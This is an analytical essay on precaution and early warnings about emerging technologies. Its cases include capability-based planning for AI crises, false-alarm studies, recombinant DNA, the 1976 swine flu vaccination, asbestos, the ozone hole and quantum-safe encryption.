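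For their other illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone used interviews with 25 experts about what kept machine learning from matching an average adult at economically useful tasks. They drew the map themselves and found three candidate canaries. One was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it in new situations, which they expected to make continual learning and several other skills possible.

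The method also suits biology. Zhu's checkpoint for mirror life, the first ordinary self-replicating cell, is in effect a canary.

Nobody has yet shown that canaries chosen in this way give reliable warnings. Cremer and Whittlestone presented their examples as illustrations and said that only trials could establish the method's accuracy. The voter example gives some reason for doubt. Chatbots that could hold a fluent conversation became widely available less than two years after the article appeared, mostly through general progress in language models. An agency watching for advances in recognising emotion might well have missed that progress.

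Cremer and Whittlestone recommend a low bar for calling something a canary, since watching one needlessly does less harm than missing an important change. The tables in the opening section support this for any response no more burdensome than watching. But Cremer and Whittlestone also acknowledge that a good map could speed up the research it tracks by showing scientists which problems to solve first. The method also assumes some delay between the canary and the event, and later evidence on response times tests that assumption.

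### Preparing without a forecast

To map milestones, planners must first name the event they are worried about. When signals are weakest, experts may not agree on what that event is. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, suggest that a government list very different crises and ask what it would need to be able to do in each, rather than rank dangers by likelihood. It would then build the capabilities that help in many of them. Defence planners have long worked this way.

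Ranking risks by likelihood can fail, as it did in the United Kingdom. Pandemic influenza was at the top of the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people without symptoms could pass on. Mengesha and colleagues also report that the UK's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year.

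Both cut-offs would exclude dangers worth some effort. The two-year horizon excludes any risk a decade away, however likely it is by then, so the assessment would have left out mirror bacteria when Adamala and colleagues published their warning. The likelihood floor excludes improbable risks however large the loss would be. A 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing all of Britain's nearly 70 million people averages about 700 deaths a year, and many governments spend heavily to prevent fewer.

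The forty-person agency could apply capability-based planning without any probabilities by imagining one crisis for each of its four technologies and asking which preparations would help.

| Preparation | Toxic chemical | Escaped virus | Reactor accident | AI failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A named official in charge and a 24-hour contact line | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legal power to halt an activity for a week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
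| A laboratory that can test samples | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Iodine tablets | No | No | Yes | No |

The agency should first set up the contact line and the power to halt an activity, because both are useful in every case. It can do this without deciding whether a virus is more likely to escape than a reactor is to fail.

The choice of scenarios can reintroduce probabilities. If the planners had imagined nine reactor accidents and one crisis of each other kind, iodine tablets would help in nine cases out of twelve and the laboratory in only two. Similarly, 12 of the 15 scenarios behind a US federal list of emergency capabilities involved terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues try to limit this bias by declaring in advance how the scenarios must differ. For cyberattacks, for example, they vary whether anyone intends the harm, whether many people or only a few have access to the AI system, and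 whether a human approves its actions, which gives eight combinations to cover.

For each scenario, a rater asks whether a capability applies, whether a competent government could provide it in time without preparation, and whether anything could replace it. The rater then scores how well the capability would work and how much harm it might do to others. A government that wants no regrets could use the results to choose capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely backfire, while one that fears the worst case would choose those that only the worst scenarios require.

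In the pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of these selection rules. Both did much worse when raters counted only measures that would stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, while the ability to contain an AI system already in use ranked first, at 32%. Coordination seems to be useful in almost all cases but is seldom enough to stop a crisis by itself.

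These results are very preliminary, and Mengesha and colleagues say they consider the ranking tentative. The team rated only 13 of its 65 capabilities, none of them more than twice, and had no outside panel of experts. A full assessment would take thousands of judgements. The ratings also describe what a generic competent government would need rather than what any actual government has.

One finding would limit the case for small steps if a larger study confirmed it. When an AI system had escaped human control, up to 12 of the 13 rated capabilities were indispensable, so the response would fail if any one of them were missing. A government that built six of the twelve might have gained almost nothing. Similarly, Mengesha and colleagues point out that the reporting duties in force in California and due in New York in January 2027 rely on whoever receives a report being able to find the cause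 and contain the damage. They would start cheaply, by naming a lead institution for each kind of crisis and checking its contacts with developers and allied regulators. In the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and the COVID-19 pandemic, governments built such networks only after the crisis had begun.

### Rules are hard to undo as well

The case for small steps depends on governments being able to reverse them. The OECD notes that policy costs may be irreversible too, as when firms buy equipment that has only one use. A company that builds a testing laboratory to comply with a rule does not get its money back if the government repeals the rule. Officials may also never revisit the rule, as Thierer's figures on unamended regulations suggest.

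The two-period example can account for rules that persist. Suppose, as a pessimistic guess, that the agency fails to lift 68% of its temporary holds even after research has shown the technology to be harmless. Holding then beats immediate permission only above 14.4%, instead of 9.1%. A process rule that the agency never reviews might impose a total burden of 3 rather than 1. It would still be the best choice between 3.75% and 23% if holds really were temporary. Persistence therefore weakens the case for a hold considerably but leaves most of the case for a light process rule intact.

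*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that regulators of new technologies review each rule periodically by default and update it as they learn more. They would also treat each rule as a possible source of harm, since companies may evade it or it may provoke a backlash. This approach helps if the reviews happen. But frequent revision makes long-term investment harder, because a firm planning a factory that will last thirty years needs to know what the rules will be.

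Companies also worry that a duty to report will lead to restrictions. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the reports persuaded policymakers, and that a democracy should not protect itself from information. That answer is sound but incomplete, because policymakers can draw the wrong conclusions from reports. When a new duty takes effect, the number of recorded incidents will rise even if the technology is no more dangerous. An official who mistakes this rise for growing danger will raise a false alarm, so officials should compare incident counts only between periods with the same reporting rules.

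### Learning does not always favour caution

In Arrow and Fisher's case, the prospect of learning is a reason to hold back, but the economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that expecting better information can push today's decision in either direction. In 2000, Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich applied this kind of reasoning to the precautionary principle and found that the prospect of scientific progress justifies stronger prevention today only if people have certain attitudes to risk.

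Expecting to learn more can justify a bolder first step. For example, a lake might safely absorb a total of either 2 or 10 tonnes of a pesticide, with equal probability. A regulator who won't risk exceeding the limit, and expects never to learn which it is, must keep the total to 2 tonnes, perhaps 1 tonne this year and 1 next year. If she knows that research will identify the limit before next year, she can allow somewhat more than 1 tonne now, because there is an even chance that she can allow several tonnes next year. If the limit turns out to be 2 tonnes, she can still stay within it by allowing less next year.

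The difference is that the regulator can correct this year's decision by allowing less use next year, whereas Arrow and Fisher's government cannot restore the valley. Hanemann (1989) likewise finds that some conclusions about option value change when development can be partial rather than all or nothing. An agency should therefore ask whether a later restriction could make up for early use, as it often could for a pollutant that stays well below a dangerous level for years.

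### Study as a substitute for action

A government can also commission study after study to avoid a decision. Casper and colleagues find that the tobacco industry's tactic of demanding more proof also appeared in the debates over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming needed more observation and was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". Such a claim is hard to refute because scientists can always find something more to observe.

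Option value gives less support to this kind of delay than it seems to. In the two-period example, the agency holds the technology back while it waits for the research. When a product is already on sale, waiting leaves people exposed to it until the study ends. Suppose the product does 10 units of harm a year if it is dangerous, and the probability of that is 9.3%. Waiting for a five-year study then allows about 4.6 units of harm on average, which the agency should weigh against the study's benefits. If suspending sales for five years would lead to losses of less than 4.6 units, the agency should suspend them while it studies the product.

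The agency can make delay harder by announcing at the start when the study will end, which results would lead to a restriction, and what it will do if the results are unclear. Otherwise, an inconclusive result is likely to lead to another study, and the technology may become hard to change before the studies end.

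## How often early warnings turn out to be right

The share of early warnings that prove right matters less than either side of the debate over precaution supposes, because a kind of warning can be wrong most of the time and still be worth acting on. People who would wait for proof expect most early warnings to be wrong, while supporters of precaution point to warnings that turned out to be right.

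Suppose the agency reviews 1,000 suspected technologies, of which 50, or 5%, are dangerous. It receives warnings about 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the harmless ones, so 40 warnings are right and 190 are wrong. Only about 17% of the warnings are right, but the licensing scheme in the earlier example was worth its cost at any probability of danger above 5%. Licensing all 230 flagged technologies costs 230 units and averts losses of 800. Of the other 770 technologies, 10, or 1.3%, are dangerous, so the agency can reasonably leave that group alone.

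The same warnings would be right less often among safer technologies. If only 1% of the 1,000 were dangerous, 8 of 206 warnings would be right, or 3.9%, and licensing would no longer be worthwhile. So the share of warnings about pesticides that are right, for instance, may be a poor guide to the share for reactors. Even a 17% share is well below the 50% at which a ban became better than licensing.

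### Eighty-eight claimed false alarms

While preparing its first volume of case studies, the European Environment Agency invited industry representatives to submit cases of needless precaution, but this produced no suitable examples. For the second volume (2013), Hansen and Tickner (*The precautionary principle and false alarms*) looked for such cases by searching the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm, most of them in a few works on health scares and regulation.

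Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if it passed two tests. First, a public authority had to have acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label. Paying for a study did not count. Second, later evidence had to give at least "high confidence", which they defined as 67% or more, that the activity did not pose the risk. They relied on international expert panels where they could, then on national bodies, and otherwise on journal articles.

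Their full list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence is unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Nobody regulated the activity | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The measure would replace one risk with another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
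| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four false alarms were about a technology. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think it does not do so in humans. American regulators also withdrew permission for irradiated bacon in 1968, after animal studies seemed to show harm, and approved no further uses of food irradiation until the 1980s. By then a World Health Organization review had found irradiated food safe to eat. The other two were about natural hazards: a maize disease in 1971 and swine flu in 1976.

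Hansen and Tickner upheld four of 88 complaints by critics about false alarms, and they conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their review doesn't measure the share of all warnings that were wrong, so it doesn't establish the stronger claim in BusinessGreen's *Evidence backs greater role for environmental 'precautionary principle'* that scientists' early alarms about new technologies "are rarely false". The warning that the MMR vaccine caused autism was false, for example, but it isn't among the four because health authorities never restricted the vaccine.

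The list can give a rough range for how often the warnings themselves were right. If we count all 11 unregulated alarms as false and leave out the 13 cases of incomplete or substituted risks, 28 of the 43 settled warnings were right, or 65%. If all 32 unsettled warnings also turn out to be false, the share falls to 37%. Even 37% is fairly high for a list of warnings that people had singled out as mistaken.

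These figures assume that the 28 risks were real, which the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox disputes. His *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) replies to an earlier version of the review, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner's *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox objects that they sometimes called a risk real because nobody knew a safe level of exposure, or because regulators had deliberately assumed the worst. Under such criteria, a nonexistent risk could count as real. The Scientific Alliance, a British group critical of precautionary regulation, complained in a commentary on Cambridge Network that the second test rests on subjective judgement. It also objected to leaving genetically modified crops in the unsettled category, but wrongly said that Hansen and Tickner had put the MMR vaccine there too.

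The dispute is partly about what counts as a false alarm. ACSH's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, which supplied 28 of the 88 cases, includes scares in which people exaggerated a very small risk. Hansen and Tickner ask only whether the risk exists. On acid rain, a US federal programme reported in 1996 that most forests showed no known damage, but that pollution had harmed sensitive spruce and fir forests in the eastern mountains. Hansen and Tickner called the risk real on that basis. A critic could accept the same findings and still think the controls cost more than the damage. An agency that matches effort to expected loss would need to know the size of the harm, which is not part of the verdicts.

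The review also describes regulators who were already reluctant to act. Hansen and Tickner suggest that agencies concentrate on avoiding false alarms, and that courts and procedures slow them down. Such agencies would issue few needless rules even if many of the warnings were wrong. In the opening example, lowering the bar from the highest level to the middle one caught six more dangers but added 97 false alarms. So the small number of needless rules is a reason to consider lowering the bar, but it doesn't show how many false alarms would follow.

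### A less selective sample

Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book by the sociologist Allan Mazur, who started from warnings rather than complaints about them. He took 31 public controversies about technology and health from 1948 to 1971, which an earlier researcher had listed, and judged each warning with about thirty more years of evidence. He found that 18 of the warnings (58%) were valid and 13 were not.

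With only 31 cases, the true share of warnings that turn out to be right could be anywhere from about 41% to 74%, even if the cases were a random sample. They were not, because a warning had to become a public controversy to be listed, and many weaker warnings presumably never did. The share among all warnings that reach an agency is therefore probably lower, perhaps much lower.

Mazur also looked for features that distinguished true warnings from false ones when they first appeared. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from officials or citizen groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when few other health scares were in the news. The amount of publicity made no difference. These clues can help a small agency decide what to read first, but they can also mislead. For example,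 Rachel Carson warned about the pesticide DDT in *Silent Spring* as a journalist and citizen, at a time when other health scares were fresh in people's minds.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, mostly *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some biologists feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. The warning was theoretical, since nobody had fallen ill.

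In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and using DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses. The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976.

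The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut, and specialists concluded that nobody could easily turn it into an epidemic strain. In 1979, government scientists reported that the DNA of a mouse tumour virus, when carried by bacteria, was far less infectious than the virus itself. The NIH began to relax its guidelines at the end of 1978. By the early 1980s, most experiments were exempt or required only ordinary laboratory precautions.

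The main drawback of the restrictions was delay. In 1978, a Harvard group had to use a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England to try to clone the human insulin gene, and it failed. A rival team in California avoided the restriction by building the gene from chemicals, and its insulin was on sale by 1983. James Watson, who co-discovered DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but came to regard the episode as a mistake.

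The fear that recombinant DNA would cause a cancer epidemic seems to meet Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm, but recombinant DNA is not among their 88 cases. The worry about toxins had some basis, and the NIH still requires special approval to clone genes for the most poisonous toxins.

The NIH's rules on recombinant DNA research were guidelines rather than laws, so the agency could change them without asking Congress, which debated several bills on the subject in 1977 and passed none. The NIH relaxed the guidelines in stages, which also tested whether they had been necessary. If strict containment had been preventing outbreaks, some should have appeared as more laboratories worked without it.

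### The swine flu campaign of 1976

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one of them died after a forced march. The cause was a new strain of influenza that resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. According to Hansen and Tickner, the outbreak also fitted three widely held theories. The first was that a new strain appears at a low level late in one flu season and returns as an epidemic in the next. The second was that major epidemics occur about every eleven years, which made one due in 1977. The third was that dangerous strains return after sixty or seventy years.

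In March, the advisers to the Center for Disease Control (CDC) favoured vaccinating the population as soon as possible. One member suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee hardly discussed this. The CDC's director, David Sencer, and a few others reportedly considered it during a break and decided that distributing the vaccine would take too long. President Gerald Ford, who later said "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution", announced on 24 March that he would ask Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country.

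There was contrary evidence before the vaccinations began. British researchers had given the virus to six volunteers, and four developed only minor symptoms. An American study on monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. The campaign went ahead, and about 40 million of 200 million people received the vaccine.

By mid-December, the CDC had received reports of 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis, including six deaths. The disease had affected between one in 100,000 and one in 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The CDC suspended the vaccination campaign, and the expected pandemic never came. Later research put the added risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or about 400 cases in all.

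The federal government spent over $100 million on the campaign, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and they probably cost about another $100 million in compensation and legal expenses. Hansen and Tickner also list benefits, such as a national disease surveillance system and better knowledge of vaccines and of Guillain-Barré syndrome.

Ford's decision looks better when compared with the harm a pandemic would have done. The 1968 pandemic killed about 33,000 Americans and cost $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have averted half of a similar economic loss, a campaign costing $135 million was worthwhile if the probability of a pandemic was above about 7%. At the eventual cost of about $225 million, the threshold was about 12%. Hansen and Tickner think it is not obvious, even with hindsight, that the decision was wrong.

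The choice between vaccinating at once and storing the vaccine is harder to judge. Suppose making the vaccine costs $100 million and giving it to people, including side effects and claims, costs $125 million. If a pandemic has a 10% probability and vaccinating at once would avert $3 billion of its losses, then vaccinating at once is worth $75 million on average after costs. Storage also costs $100 million for certain, but the other $125 million is spent only if the pandemic comes. Storage is therefore better if late vaccination would avert more than about 63% of the losses that early vaccination would. Sencer had some reason to doubt that late vaccination would work that well, because in 1957 health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses before massive outbreaks occurred.

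The NIH's response was easier to reverse than the CDC's. The NIH could relax a guideline once the evidence improved, and laboratories could then do the postponed experiments. The CDC could stop vaccinating, but it could not undo the injections already given. Before an agency starts something it cannot undo, it should at least set a date for reviewing new evidence.

### What distorts the record

Most collections of cases were compiled by people who already knew the outcomes. The case studies in the European Environment Agency's first volume were all misses. After a disaster, an investigator can usually find somebody who predicted it, but few people go back to look for predictions of disasters that never happened. This can greatly inflate the apparent share of warnings that were right. Suppose a historian hears of all 40 right warnings in the example at the start of this section, but only one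 in twenty of the 190 wrong ones. About 81% of the warnings she knows of will be right, compared with 17% of all the warnings. Somebody who collects health scares can make the opposite error and underestimate the share that were right.

Successful prevention can also look like a false alarm. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read the year 2000 as 1900. By common estimates, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars finding and fixing this Year 2000 bug. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the danger had been invented or greatly exaggerated.

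A quiet night in a well-prepared country is very weak evidence that the Y2K bug was harmless. If the bug was dangerous and the repairs had a 95% chance of working, a quiet night was still 95% as likely as it would have been with a harmless bug, a likelihood ratio of 0.95. Countries that did little to prepare are more informative. Italy and Russia reportedly prepared much less than the United States and also avoided disaster, which suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary. But they depended less on computers and used software that international suppliers had already repaired. The bug did cause harm in some places where nobody had fixed it. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

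Some warnings stay unsettled because almost nothing could disprove them. Hansen and Tickner note that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had placed only one substance in its category for things that probably do not cause cancer in humans. Researchers can show that something is dangerous by finding victims, but showing that it is safe may take decades of data on every kind of exposure. Suppose 20 of 100 warnings are right, and researchers settle three-quarters of the right ones and a quarter of the wrong ones. They will have confirmed 15 dangers and 20 false alarms, so 43% of the settled warnings will be right, more than twice the true share for all warnings. This difference may partly explain Hansen and Tickner's count of 28 real risks and 32 unsettled ones.

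Dangers that are hard to study tend to accumulate on any list of current worries, because research can't rule them out. Suppose officials begin with ten technologies that each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and researchers can settle the question for only five. They will probably clear four or five of these. The remaining worries will mostly be the ones nobody can study, each of which still has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Climate scientists can test their models against past changes in temperature, while people who worry about losing control of advanced AI have much less to test their arguments against. If such a worry lasts for years, that is not much evidence that it is right, but it is not evidence that it is wrong either.

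An agency could avoid some of these distortions by recording every warning when it arrives, with an estimated probability, and checking later whether it was right. Medicines regulators come closest to this. *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* uses a European register of signals from September 2012 to May 2016, including those that regulators closed without acting. But a change to a drug's label only shows that the regulator was persuaded. According to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*, no standard for deciding whether a safety signal was true is generally accepted. About two-thirds of the major safety actions that US regulators took in 2009 relied on individual case reports.

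### Whether past false alarms discredit the next warning

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argues that people make too much of earlier false alarms. He imagines a doctor who warns someone that an untested drug might not be safe. The person takes 100 mg and is fine. The doctor warns against 250 mg and then 500 mg, and both doses prove harmless. The person decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander points out that the doctor never predicted that a particular dose would kill, only that one of them might. He applies the argument to people who worry about each larger AI model, among others.

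Whether he is right depends on how good the original reasons for expecting harm were. Suppose a drug can be given in ten increasing doses. If it is lethal at all, it is equally likely to become lethal at any of the ten. One doctor starts out 90% sure that some dose is lethal, and another starts at 10%.

| | Doctor who starts at 90% | Doctor who starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first dose kills | 9% | 1% |
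| Belief that some dose is lethal, after five safe doses | 82% | 5.3% |
| Chance that the sixth dose kills | 16% | 1.1% |
| Chance that the tenth dose kills, after nine safe doses | 47% | 1.1% |

Each safe dose makes both doctors a little less sure that the drug is lethal. But the first doctor has more reason to fear the next dose, because fewer doses remain at which the harm could begin. This supports Alexander when there is strong independent evidence of a threshold, as there is for most drugs, but it gives little support to someone whose only reason for fearing the sixth dose is that she feared the first five.

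The argument also works only for people who made modest predictions. If a doctor estimated that each dose had a 50% chance of being fatal, and she was right, the chance of five safe doses was about 3%. If a colleague estimated 5% and was right, it was about 77%. Five safe doses therefore favour the colleague's estimate by about 25 to 1.

Alexander's example involves repeated warnings about one danger. If a campaign group has instead warned about ten different chemicals and all ten were harmless, an official should conclude that the group often warns about harmless things. Suppose the official in the example at the start of this section had estimated that 20% of harmless technologies draw a warning, and now raises that estimate to 60%. The share of warnings that are right then falls from 17% to 6.6%. She has good reason to take the group less seriously, but its next warning would still narrowly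 justify licensing.

Acting on every early warning does cumulative harm, even if each decision is reasonable at the time. Mazur points out that false alarms waste money and frighten people needlessly, and that regulators who act on them lose credibility and become less able to handle the next risk.

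## Whether strong evidence arrives in time

An agency that waits for strong evidence raises few false alarms, but waiting is safe only if the lead time left when that evidence arrives is longer than the agency's response time.

Suppose a new solvent will cause harm that nobody can prevent after 2040. The agency needs six years to respond, so it has to start by 2034. A theoretical argument in 2026 would leave it 14 years, a laboratory precursor in 2031 would leave 9, and the first measured harm in 2037 would leave 3. The agency can therefore wait for the precursor but not for measured harm. If it drafted the rule in advance and cut its response time to two years, it could wait for measured harm too.

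### Why strong signals tend to come late

The strongest signal is the harm itself, which comes too late for the first victims. Waiting for that signal may be tolerable when a few cases can reveal the danger in time to protect others, as with vinyl chloride, but not when the first case is itself a catastrophe, as it might be with a mirror bacterium.

Many harms also appear long after the exposure. Suppose a substance causes a disease that takes 30 years to develop, and its use grows by 7% a year. When the people exposed in the first year fall ill, yearly use is about 7.6 times its first-year level, and total exposure is about 94 times that of the first year. Even if a ban ended all exposure that day, about 99% of the cases would still be to come.

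As Collingridge warned, the time needed to respond usually grows while evidence accumulates, because people build other things around the technology. A company can change the propellant in a spray can within a year or two, but a refrigerator designed for one coolant may run for twenty years.

Measuring instruments can understate a danger. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in 1986, most of the staff's radiation meters could read no higher than 3.6 roentgens an hour. Managers reported that figure, although levels near the destroyed reactor were thousands of times higher. A reading at the top of a meter's scale shows only that the level is at least that high, but people easily mistake it for the actual level.

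### Asbestos

Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers. In 1930, two government investigators found scarred lungs in about a quarter of the 363 workers they examined, and Britain made rules on factory dust the next year. By 1960, researchers had linked asbestos to lung cancer and to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually appears 20 to 50 years after exposure. In 1999, Britain banned the last type still in use, and the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a rule against that type in 2024. Mesothelioma still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain.

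Late evidence explains only part of this delay, because much of it came after the evidence was strong. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A Dutch estimate in the European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies helps to separate the effects of late evidence from those of slow action. By that estimate, a ban in 1965, when the link with mesothelioma was plausible but unproven, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030. It would have come too late for the other 18,600.

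### The ozone warning of 1974

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were popular in spray cans and refrigerators because they hardly react with anything. In June 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that this was also what made them dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields life from most of that light, in two steps:

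Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reactions that destroy ozone leave the chlorine atom from a CFC free again, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Because CFCs last for decades, ozone loss would continue long after factories stopped making them. An official who waited to measure the loss before acting would have to accept much more of it.

The US National Academy of Sciences reviewed the argument in September 1976. It estimated that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer, with a range of 2% to 20%. The academy thought some regulation would almost certainly be necessary but recommended up to two more years of research first, because a delay that short would add very little to the loss. This comparison of lead time with response time was reasonable given the chemistry known at the time.

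The next month, US agencies proposed a ban on most CFC aerosols, which took effect at the end of 1978. Sweden, Canada and Norway adopted similar bans. The European Community capped production capacity for the main CFCs and asked for a 30% cut in aerosol use. Nobody had yet measured any ozone loss attributable to CFCs.

The aerosol bans were cheap because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps. Governments mostly left refrigeration, foams and solvents alone. World production of the two main CFCs fell by roughly a quarter after 1974, then climbed back to about its old level by 1987 as these other uses grew. Production had been growing by more than 10% a year before 1974, and even at 10% it would have reached about 3.5 times its 1974 level by 1987. The bans explain only part of the difference, since the warning also put consumers off aerosols and the economy slowed. But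 the response to a theoretical argument probably kept a very large quantity of CFCs out of the air.

### The hole

The warning became weaker before it became stronger. As chemists measured the reactions more accurately, later academy reports revised the expected loss.

| Academy report | Eventual loss of ozone if emissions continued |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5% to 9% |
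| 1984 | 2% to 4% |

In October 1984, ozone over Halley Bay, a British research station in Antarctica, was about 40% below its level in earlier decades, even though the latest estimate had given officials good reason to relax. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published this finding in May 1985. The models had missed the loss because they left out reactions on the surface of cloud particles in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere. Molina and Rowland had been right that CFCs would destroy ozone, but nobody had predicted such a large loss in one place so soon.

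NASA's computer program marked satellite ozone readings below 180 units as suspect but kept them. *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990), by the statistician Friedrich Pukelsheim, corrects the popular story that the program had thrown away years of data on the hole as impossible. In 1984, NASA scientists noticed how many of the marked readings came from Antarctica in October 1983. An instrument at the South Pole had given readings of about 300 units, so they suspected the satellite. The ground readings later turned out to be wrong. The scientists had already submitted their findings to a conference when the British article appeared.

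Farman's group had been cautious too. It had seen low values for several springs and checked them with a replacement instrument before publishing. Both teams behaved sensibly, but together their checks delayed the public warning by years. A rule that marks surprising data as suspect reduces false alarms, but it delays the strongest signals most because they are the most surprising.

Governments had adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, two months before the British article. The UN's meteorological agency says the convention recognised ozone loss as a global problem (WMO, 2025). It required research and cooperation but no cuts. Under the Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. The ozone hole had made negotiators more anxious, but they signed about two weeks before the first results from research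 flights over Antarctica firmly linked it to chlorine. They therefore agreed to an expensive measure when they had evidence of damage but no proof of its cause.

Halving CFC use, as the Montreal Protocol first required, would not have stopped chlorine from building up. The treaty also required regular scientific reviews, and governments used them to tighten it. In 1990 they agreed to end production of the main CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996. The strongest evidence influenced the outcome quickly because a treaty, a staff and substitutes for some uses already existed.

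### How long recovery takes

According to the 2022 international assessment, cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) gives a slightly later estimate for the Antarctic, the 2070s. The hole will therefore last some eighty years after its discovery, even though the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, counts 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances as phased out.

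Strong evidence therefore came too late to prevent the ozone hole, but in time to prevent much greater ozone loss. Paul Newman and colleagues modelled a world without controls in *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009). In their model, emissions grew by 3% a year and about two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065.

The ozone layer's recovery is hard to see in a single year. WMO (2026) reports that the 2025 ozone hole was one of the smallest in decades. The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres in its peak season. NOAA (2026), the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica. The hole would have been even larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000.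 Anyone who judged the treaty by either year alone would be misled, so officials need long records to tell whether a measure has worked.

Officials also need enough monitoring instruments. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that companies using these substances as raw material for other chemicals typically release 3.6% of the amount produced, compared with 0.5% in the study's reference case. If this continues, it could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years. The Ozone Secretariat reports that the treaty's members discussed new monitoring stations in poorly covered regions at their November 2026 meeting but could not agree on how to run them.

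### Encryption and quantum computers

With encryption, waiting for measured harm would mean acting too late. Much of the encryption on the internet relies on calculations that ordinary computers cannot do in any useful time, such as finding the two prime numbers whose product is a given very large number. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor proved that a large enough quantum computer could do this quickly. Nobody has built one that large, but an attacker can copy encrypted messages today and read them once one exists.

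The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca put the problem as an inequality. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the number of years needed to change to new encryption, and z the number of years until somebody has a code-breaking machine. Some data will be exposed if

x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep records secret for 25 years, needs 8 years to change its systems, and expects a machine that can break its current encryption to exist in 15 years. If it starts in 2026, it finishes in 2034. The last records under the old encryption must stay secret until 2059, but an attacker who copied them can read them from 2041. They are exposed for 18 years, which is 25 + 8 − 15. To avoid any exposure, the hospital would have had to finish by 2016. A shop that also needs 8 years to change its systems, but must protect a payment for only a year, can wait because 1 + 8 is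 less than 15.

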